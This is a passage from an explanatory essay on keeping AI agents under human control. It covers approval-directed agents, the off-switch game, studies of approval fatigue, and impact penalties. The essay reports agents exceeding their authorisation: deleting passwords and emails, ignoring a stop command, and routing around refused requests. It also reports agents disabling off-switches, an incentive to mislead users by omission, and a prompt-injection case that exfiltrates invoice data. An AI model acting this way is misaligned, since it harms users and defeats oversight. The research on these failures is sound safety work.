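The drawback is that users may become complacent as an agent's plans improve. If the agent is right 99 per cent of the time, they may check its plans less carefully or not at all, even though it still occasionally makes a terrible mistake.

Paul Christiano's proposal, set out in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, makes a person's judgement the basis of every action. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

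$$a^* = \arg\max_a E[r_{\text{Hugh}}(a)].$$

A shop agent that maximises profit invents a competitor's quote because this raises profit. An approval-directed agent invents one only if it expects that the owner, after thinking for a few hours, would rate the lie above the alternatives.

Hugh's ratings must reflect how serious a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing under his car, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates staying put 0.995 even when the bridge is safe, staying put has the higher expected rating, so Arthur stays.

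Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of the two is less capable, him or Hugh, because an action must look good to both. Christiano accepts this limit partly because he expects such an agent to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work. An agent with a badly specified goal, by contrast, may have a reason to hide the problem from its users.

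In most cases Arthur predicts Hugh's rating instead of asking for it. This lets one person oversee many agents, but it is not consent in Singh's sense, because Hugh has not communicated any. Christiano recommends that Arthur sometimes consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if Arthur thinks he already knows the answer, since he could be wrong.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much less safe an agent becomes if it predicts a person's answers instead of asking. Christiano imagined changing a safe agent that always consults a person so that it consults them only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of their answer. He argued that the new agent could cause a catastrophe only if it predicted wrongly or if the original agent was unsafe too. Yudkowsky worried that correct predictions could also be dangerous, because an agent that searches hard enough for plans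 a person would approve may find an extreme plan that the person would approve by mistake.

Christiano's answer is to make the agent's internal steps approval-directed too, so that it never searches for errors in Hugh's ratings. He thinks the most important open question about the proposal is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* also leaves "the operator" and "upon reflection" without the exact definitions that a formal version needs.

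### Models that draft and people who choose

Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, would divide the work among several AI systems. In an "open agency", some models produce a variety of plans, other models criticise and compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen steps with fixed budgets and schedules. A follow-up article, *Role Architectures*, says that "choice is a human function", which AI systems support by evaluating and explaining the options.

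For the shop, a planning model might draft five ways to raise profit. A critic would flag one that leaves 60 customers without refunds, and the owner would choose from the other four. An agent with access only to the advertising account would then carry out one month of the chosen plan, and the owner would review the results before the next month. This gives the owner several plans to choose from, whereas an approve button only lets them accept or reject one. But the owner can still choose only from plans that the models drafted.

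Drexler thinks the arrangement suits long projects that need several kinds of expertise, such as building a factory or developing a drug. It is a poor fit for driving a car, where decisions come too fast. One very capable model could fill all the roles. *Role Architectures* argues that extra checks are cheap because they use computing time and require no salaries. However, a critic that runs on the same model as the planner may miss the same errors, in which case the arrangement would provide fewer independent opinions than it has roles.

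### The off-switch game

Everything so far assumes that the agent will wait for an answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when it has a reason to. In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value $U$ to a person. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to produce value for the person.

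If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U], 0\}.$$

This is the expected value of asking, minus the value of the better of the other two options.

Suppose the shop agent is considering a deep discount. It assigns a 0.6 probability to the discount being worth +10 to the owner, and a 0.4 probability to it being worth −20 because the owner would hate the harm to the shop's reputation.

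| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Stops | | 0 |
| Asks an owner who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Asks an owner who is right 80% of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) | 3.2 |
| Asks an owner who approves 97% of everything | 0.97 × (−2) | about −1.9 |

With a perfect judge, $\Delta = 6 - 0 = 6$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting or stopping, and is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad. The agent loses nothing if the person switches it off, because the person does so only when the action would have done harm.

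An owner who is right 80 per cent of the time is still worth asking. If the owner is right with probability $q$, asking about this discount has an expected value of $14q - 8$, so asking is better than stopping as long as the owner is right more than 57 per cent of the time.

The owner who approves 97 per cent of everything gives the agent no information about an action's value. If the chance of approval $p$ does not depend on that value, asking is worth $p \times E[U]$. This lies between the value of acting and the value of stopping, so asking can never beat the better of the two. In this example the agent should stop. If the discount had a positive expected value, the agent would do better to act without asking.

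An agent also has less reason to ask when it is more confident. If the probability that the discount is good rises to 0.9, acting is worth 7, while asking an owner who is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 6.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. The worry is that an agent will wrongly treat its owner like the toddler.

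The original off-switch game modeled a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and showed that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In the original model, a designer can make a robot defer more by making it less certain of what people want, but beyond some point this makes the robot less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so keeping a person in control may reduce its usefulness more as decisions become more complex.

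In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the proof depends on strong assumptions. One is that the agent always values information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally avoid information, because evidence can mislead. Another is that the agent understands the user's answer correctly. In Neth's example, an assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has 40.5. Asking stops being worthwhile if the assistant misunderstands the answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

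The game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is the old or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the values of running the code:

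| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The person is therefore better off when the assistant sometimes doesn't ask, even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant is perfectly loyal.

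An assistant that can tell the person everything it has observed can always leave the decision to them. Garber and colleagues proved that giving the person more information, or adding a limited channel for messages, can make the assistant defer less often, although neither ever lowers the best achievable value.

An owner doesn't have to rely on these incentives if the bank requires the owner's own code for every payment. The incentives matter when an agent can get around such a block, as OpenAI's agents did with several restrictions in 2026.

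### Approval that the agent has shaped

The most serious objection to consent is that the owner usually learns about a proposal from the agent seeking approval for it. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that an agent has a default incentive to influence its users whenever achieving its goal involves them. For example, an agent that takes instructions would expect more success if its users gave it easier ones. The shop agent could get a poor supplier approved without stating anything false, by leaving a better quote out of its message.

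Drexler's independent critics are one safeguard against an agent misleading the person whose consent it needs. Another is to use approval-directed agents that never look for errors in a person's judgement. The bank can also show the owner the payee and the amount directly, so that the owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. None of these measures would reveal a cheaper supplier that the agent never mentioned, unless a second system searched for suppliers independently.

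### Plans that a person cannot judge

Some good plans are too complicated for the owner to assess. If the agent proposes 4,000 price changes based on patterns in two years of sales, the owner can either approve them on trust or refuse them and lose the benefit. Approval on trust fails Singh's test, since the owner doesn't know what the plan involves.

Christiano replies that Arthur can predict what Hugh would say if he had many hours, powerful computers and assistants to help him judge, and that earlier AI systems can help Hugh oversee more capable ones. Drexler would reject plans that come with poor explanations. Both replies rely on AI systems to inform the person, so an agent could still shape what the person sees.

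Smaller steps avoid some of this. *Role Architectures* recommends carrying out plans gradually and revising them as results come in, so the owner could approve new prices for 20 products and look at the sales after a week. This works when the effects of a bad plan appear soon. It would not have caught the cut in advertising, which raises profit straight away but loses customers half a year later.

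### People the agent never asks

The owner can give informed, free and revocable consent to a plan that harms somebody else. Singh thinks that, ideally, anyone an action might harm should consent to it. For example, an agent posting a group photograph for its user should have the agreement of the friends in it. The 60 customers with faulty kettles would be unlikely to agree to go without refunds. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge the same gap, noting that an action can be fully authorised under a harmful policy. An obedient agent may make the problem worse by giving its user more power, a temptation that Arbital calls moral hazard.

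Singh's ideal, taken literally, would be unworkable for a shop because competitors could veto every price cut. One alternative is to infer consent, for instance by treating a purchase as acceptance of the shop's terms about its agent. Singh describes an old objection to this reasoning. John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it, but then those who object are governed the same way as those who agree. Similarly, a customer who never read the shop's terms would be treated the same way as one who read and accepted them.

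A more practical approach is to write protections for outsiders into the delegation envelope. The agent would have to pay every refund the law requires and make no false statements to suppliers, and the owner could not approve exceptions. Customers still would not have consented to anything, but their refunds would no longer depend on the owner's approval.

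## Do approvals limit agents in practice?

A consent-based limit works only if people judge requests before approving them and agents keep to what people approved. Either condition can fail alone. The shop owner might study every request while the agent deletes customer records without asking, or the agent might ask before every payment while the owner approves them all without considering them. Researchers tested both conditions in 2026, mostly in separate studies.

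### How people handle requests

Programmers have the most practice approving what agents do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skim them and 20.6 per cent approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool.

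These answers are self-reported and probably flattering. In the same survey, 70.1 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions, far more than the share who said they read requests carefully. But respondents do seem to direct their attention sensibly. About three quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent do so when they didn't expect the request. A shop owner who skims 20 requests to read stock levels may still stop at one to delete the customer list. This works as long as people can recognise which requests are dangerous.

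*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of individual actions as "already showing strain", and notes that Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Salerno and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show whether users are paying attention, because a careful reviewer would also approve 93 per cent of requests if that share were harmless. To measure attention, researchers have to include requests that people ought to refuse.

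### Requests that people ought to refuse

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The agent proposed 18 actions. The tasks required 11, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

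One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another group of 35 first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. The agent then asked for their approval only where the rule was "ask". (In a third group, an AI model screened the actions first.) The table gives the share of requests for the seven unnecessary actions that people approved.

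| Action outside the task | People who approved every action | People who had written rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% |
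| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 66.8% |

People in the first group distinguished between required and unnecessary actions, though imperfectly. They let through about 94 per cent of the required actions and 40 per cent of the unnecessary ones. Some of the unnecessary approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan judged each action by whether the task needed it, and a traveller may want the insurance. That explanation fits less well for the third of the group who let the agent read private messages. People in this group spent about 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

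The people who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the people who approved every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they then approved most of the requests. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went through in this group, 133 had a person's approval. A "never" rule for private information would not have interfered with any task, since none required it, but only 10 of the 35 people chose one. They could not have known this in advance, just as a shop owner writing rules for the next six months cannot know what information the agent will need.

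It is unclear why the rule-writers approved more. They saw only the requests that their own rules had sent back, so the two columns aren't quite comparable. They felt about as much in control as everyone else. The session took around 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. People might be more careful with their own bank account, or less careful after a thousand prompts.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

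Even an attentive user can approve something they have prohibited. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Then it asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent has permission to send email, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. If the user says yes, the auditor receives the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to withhold.

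Nothing in the final request reveals the problem, which lies in where the file came from. The remedy that Hossain and colleagues propose is a monitor that records the origins of every file, using the agent's actual tool calls and ignoring its own account of them. If $L(z)$ is the set of sources behind a file $z$, and the agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading $z_1, \dots, z_k$, then

$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup L(z_2) \cup \dots \cup L(z_k).$$

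The new file inherits every source of the files it was made from, even if the agent used only part of them. So report.csv still counts as raw invoice data whatever the agent calls it, and the approval screen can show that sending it would give the auditor a file built from raw rows.

To test the screen, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four designs:

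| What the screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

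Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Rearranging those facts may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted difference between the last two designs was 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either design.

Better approval screens take time to read. If the shop agent sends 40 requests a month, reading them at 33 seconds each takes 22 minutes, which an owner can spare. If it sends 40 an hour, reading them takes more than a third of the owner's time. In an experiment where half the requests were unsafe, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones on the best screen. They would probably be less alert in a shop where only one request in a thousand is unsafe.

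### When the work looks reasonable

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people who leave an agent alone and come back to check its work. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

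The second study compared ways of summarising finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised the error 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so this is a rough comparison. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked sensible.

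In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements into a new display. People who caught an error did so faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77 per cent compared with 73. But when people missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The study had only 12 participants, so these figures could easily shift, but they suggest that a display can reassure people without improving their judgement.

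This is a problem for anyone who hopes to approve whole plans rather than single steps. A plan can show how the steps fit together, which the request to send report.csv did not. But a plan also describes a process, and processes that looked sensible misled these participants. *Waypoint* (2026) notes that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. It cites one deployed coding system in which engineers approved 82 per cent of the plans, and points out that approval alone doesn't show how carefully they reviewed the plans or how well they understood them. Reviewers also can't tell from a list of steps which ones rest on guesses.

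The evidence is better on when to check. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people confirmed an agent's work either at points along the way or only at the end. Checking along the way cut the time to finish a task by 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it, because an early mistake no longer forced them to start again. The experiment didn't compare approving a plan with approving its steps, but it does give the shop owner a reason to look at the spring sale after the first week, even if they approved the plan for it in March.

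### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Inattention and missing facts already weaken approvals, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer." Supervising an agent takes attention, expertise in the work and awareness of what the agent is doing. Agents produce more text than anyone can read and rarely need help, so their supervisors disengage. Supervisors' unused skills then decline, leaving them least prepared for the unusual cases that matter most. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in industrial settings in 1983.

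They add that developers often treat user approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals will favour plans that are easy to skim, which further weakens the next round of supervision.

The evidence for these premises is uneven. Researchers have observed the disengagement in practitioners who stopped reading prompts and in browser users who trusted a process because it looked sensible. For the decline in skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of AI use in general, which report weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. One cited study measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They present this result as initial evidence, and writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. They don't report a study that follows the same supervisors for months and tests whether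 they catch fewer planted errors at the end than at the beginning, which would settle the matter. They call the training loop "potential", and it is still a hypothesis, though a plausible one because models readily learn to produce whatever their graders reward.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a long plan is under way. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This shows that supervising agents is harder to learn than searching the web, but not that people can't learn it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues stopped caring about permissions once the requests became familiar, while another grew more cautious after reading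 horror stories about agents.

Approvals can also fail without any loss of skill. Yan's participants let through 40 per cent of the unnecessary actions within minutes of starting. A break may restore attention, but it won't restore expertise. To maintain expertise, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, so the shop owner might price a few products by hand every month. They also recommend that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and that the job go to someone who gains nothing from approving. Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. This would also supply the missing measurement, although an employer could use the same records to rate staff.

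### Do agents keep to what people authorised?

A perfect reviewer can refuse only what the agent asks about. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents go beyond their authority when nothing stops them. The researchers, mainly from Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, began with 44 documented cases in which a real agent had overstepped, and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas such as office work, shopping and finance. Each task has a contract

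$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O}),$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ describes what would complete the job and $\mathcal{O}$ lists specific actions outside the user's authorisation. A run counts as a breach if the agent takes at least one action in $\mathcal{O}$, whether or not any harm follows. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error. The agent posts a reply from the user's account, with sensitive code in it, and then reports the correct fix. It has completed the job and breached its authority.

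They tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) at two reasoning-effort settings and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs. Agents breached their authority in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6 per cent for the worst.

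This is not the rate at which agents overstep in ordinary use, because every task is based on a case where an agent had already overstepped, and each contains some pressure to do so again. On the other hand, the count covers only the actions listed in $\mathcal{O}$, so it misses anything else the agent did without permission. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, and a six-month plan gives an agent many more chances to overstep.

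Across the 24 combinations, how often agents finished their tasks was unrelated to how often they overstepped. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping (19.3 per cent at low effort, 19.1 per cent at high). In matched pairs of tasks, everyday pressures led to breaches in 23.5 per cent of runs, and malicious hidden instructions did so in 17.6 per cent. Agents that resist attackers may still overstep while trying to help.

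Agents that consulted the user before finishing breached their authority in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that did not. The link held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of work, which is encouraging for consent. But the agents chose when to ask, so caution may explain both the asking and the lower breach rate. The user was also simulated and refused every out-of-bounds proposal. A real owner would sometimes say yes, as Yan's participants did, and the action would then no longer count as a breach.

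Coding agents show the same behaviour. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that held rubbish, project files and the only copy of a set of passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords. Over about 7,500 runs, agents overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, and in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent in more permissive products. *SNARE* (2026) reports 19.51 per cent for coding scenarios built to provoke such behaviour, very close to the figure from Zhang and colleagues. That may be a coincidence, since both numbers depend on how tempting the tasks are.

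The gap between frameworks is weaker support for making agents ask than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues also used OpenHands and found almost no difference between their three harnesses, whose rates ran from 18.1 to 19.7 per cent. The two studies used different tasks, models and settings, so it's hard to say which of these differences removed the advantage. A framework that behaved well on one kind of work may not do so on another.

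### Limits in memory and limits in software

Qu and colleagues also found that Claude Code's behaviour depended heavily on the prompt's wording. In their paired scenarios, it never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1 per cent of them when they removed only that statement. A written limit can therefore work very well while it is in the agent's context.

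An agent told to wait for approval may act without it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 incident in which Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait was apparently lost when the software compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer. When she later asked about the instruction, the agent replied that it remembered it and had violated it. The instruction may still have been lost, because a model's account of its own past behaviour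 is weak evidence and Yue's question had just mentioned the rule.

Yue's limit was only a sentence in the text the model was processing, so the model could lose it, misread it or give it too little weight. A limit enforced by software doesn't depend on how the model handles an instruction. If the mail server had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, or had held each deletion until Yue confirmed it, the server would have blocked any unapproved deletions even after the model lost the instruction.

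Enforcement of this kind works fairly well in tests. When Hossain and colleagues set their monitor to block actions instead of only informing a person, one agent's unauthorised results in 120 runs under attack fell from 52 to 6, and another's fell from 58 to 7. Blocking also reduced each agent's completed jobs by four in 120 legitimate runs.

It is difficult to translate what a person wants into something software can check. Yan built a classifier that applies rules such as "never delete anything" to an agent's tools, and it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category. Permissions can also be broader than the task. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another practitioner refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped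 asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A person who refuses a request may want to forbid only that action or also the aim behind it, and few permission systems let them specify which.

### Watching and interrupting

Approval may be the wrong thing to measure. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats previewing a plan, confirming a step, and interrupting or taking over as distinct forms of oversight, and a person might neglect confirming steps but be good at interrupting. Many people seem to work this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop their agents when necessary, and Anthropic's usage data show that experienced users approve less and interrupt more. A programmer who lets an agent edit freely, watches the changes and steps in when something looks odd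 may supervise it better than one who clicks "yes" to 50 prompts.

These figures show that people interrupt agents, but not whether they do so at the right moments. To interrupt well, a person has to notice the problem in time, and the aquarium task suggests that people often don't. The agent also has to stop when told to; Yue noticed the problem at once but still lost emails. Finally, the action has to be reversible, as edits to a program usually are, but payments or insulting letters to a supplier seldom are.

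For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. That would suit a user who is at their desk, but if the user is asleep, the action is in effect approved automatically after a delay.

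## Can an agent be limited by how much it changes the world?

Approvals protect the shop owner only if someone reads the requests and the agent waits for the answers. An impact penalty requires neither, because it lowers an action's score according to how much the action changes the world. It should therefore make a damaging plan less attractive to the agent, even one that nobody foresaw.

A low-impact agent does its task and changes as little else as possible. This rule may be simpler to define or teach than a list of everything the agent must leave alone. Arbital's *Low impact* points out that such a list depends on human values in complicated ways and gives no protection once the agent can affect something the list omits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) adds that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so an arbitrary change is more likely to do serious harm than great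 good.

### Why low impact needs a baseline

Any agent changes the world at least slightly, because even the twitch of a thumb moves distant atoms. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent, so measuring its impact requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. If an agent runs a shop and kettle sales fall by 10 per cent in a week when they would have fallen by 8 per cent anyway, the agent accounts for only 2 percentage points of the fall.

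Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most proposals in one form:

$$\text{score} = R(s) - \lambda\, d(s, b).$$

$R(s)$ is the reward for the task in state $s$, $b$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference matters. Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

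| Baseline | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The shop as it was on the day the agent began |
| Inaction | The shop as it would be today if the agent had never done anything |
| Stepwise inaction | The shop as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action |

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but it gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the food. Under some penalties with this baseline, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. With either inaction baseline, it left the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten it even if the agent had done nothing.

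### Relative reachability

One way to measure the difference between two states is to ask which options the agent has destroyed. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state:

$$d(s,b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(\rho(b,x) - \rho(s,x),\, 0\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of all states, and $\rho(s,x)$ is 1 if the agent is already in state $x$ and falls towards 0 the longer it would take to get there from $s$.

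An earlier approach penalised any action the agent couldn't reverse, which made breaking one vase as bad as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred, because more states become unreachable. It also lets an agent break eggs for an omelette, as long as the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for the eggs. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. With the earlier penalty, it pushed the box into a corner and could never get it out, but with relative reachability it took a slightly longer route and pushed the box sideways. The exact measure compares every pair of states, so it is impractical for anything much larger than tiny simulated worlds like this one.

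### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) consider which goals an agent can still achieve, instead of which states it can still reach. They call their method attainable utility preservation (AUP). They assume that designers will sometimes give an agent the wrong goal and want to correct it later. If the agent has kept many other goals achievable, it has probably kept the right one achievable too, even if nobody wrote it down.

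Suppose there are $N$ other goals, called auxiliary goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well the agent could still achieve goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent's score for an action is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of the other goals. The denominator, called the scale, keeps the penalty the same if someone multiplies all the goal values by ten.

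Suppose the shop agent can sell all its stock at once (A) or offer a small discount (B). The auxiliary goals are to fill next month's orders and pay next month's bills. If the agent does nothing, each goal has a value of 10, so the scale is 20.

| | Do nothing | A: sell everything | B: small discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Value for filling orders | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Value for paying bills | 10 | 12 | 10 |
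| Total change | 0 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Change divided by scale | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Score at $\lambda = 1$ | 0 | 4.6 | 3.95 |
| Score at $\lambda = 5$ | 0 | 3 | 3.75 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the agent sells everything, and at $\lambda = 5$ it offers the discount. The two options score the same when $5 - 0.4\lambda = 4 - 0.05\lambda$, which gives $\lambda = 1/0.35 \approx 2.86$. Above $\lambda = 80$ even the discount scores less than 0, so the agent does nothing.

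Selling everything makes the bills easier to pay, yet this improvement adds 2 to the total change. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. The same reasoning applies to a shop agent that hoards cash. However, the penalty also discourages improvements the owner would welcome.

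### Early tests in small worlds

The original experiments used five gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares. The 30 auxiliary goals were random and contained no description of a side effect. Turner and colleagues compared an ordinary learning agent with agents that used relative reachability or AUP:

| Unwanted behaviour | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
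| Pushes a crate into a corner for good | Yes | No | No |
| Bumps into a person | Yes | No | No |
| Disables its off-switch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back | No | Yes | No |
| Stops a pallet on its way to a person | No | No | No |

AUP passed the crate test with as few as five random goals. But the successful AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version without a model disabled the off-switch because it compared each action with only one moment of inaction and so missed the delayed effect. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalised gains.

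A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers counted how much it disturbed green patterns that its task didn't mention. In the one task where new cells appeared at random, AUP with a single randomly generated auxiliary goal earned 111 per cent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 per cent of its side effects. In a simpler version of that task, without the random cells, AUP also earned more reward than the ordinary agent and caused 28 per cent of the side effects. The results were weaker in the other two tasks. In one, AUP caused three quarters of the ordinary agent's side effects, and in the other it caused 63 per cent but earned less reward.

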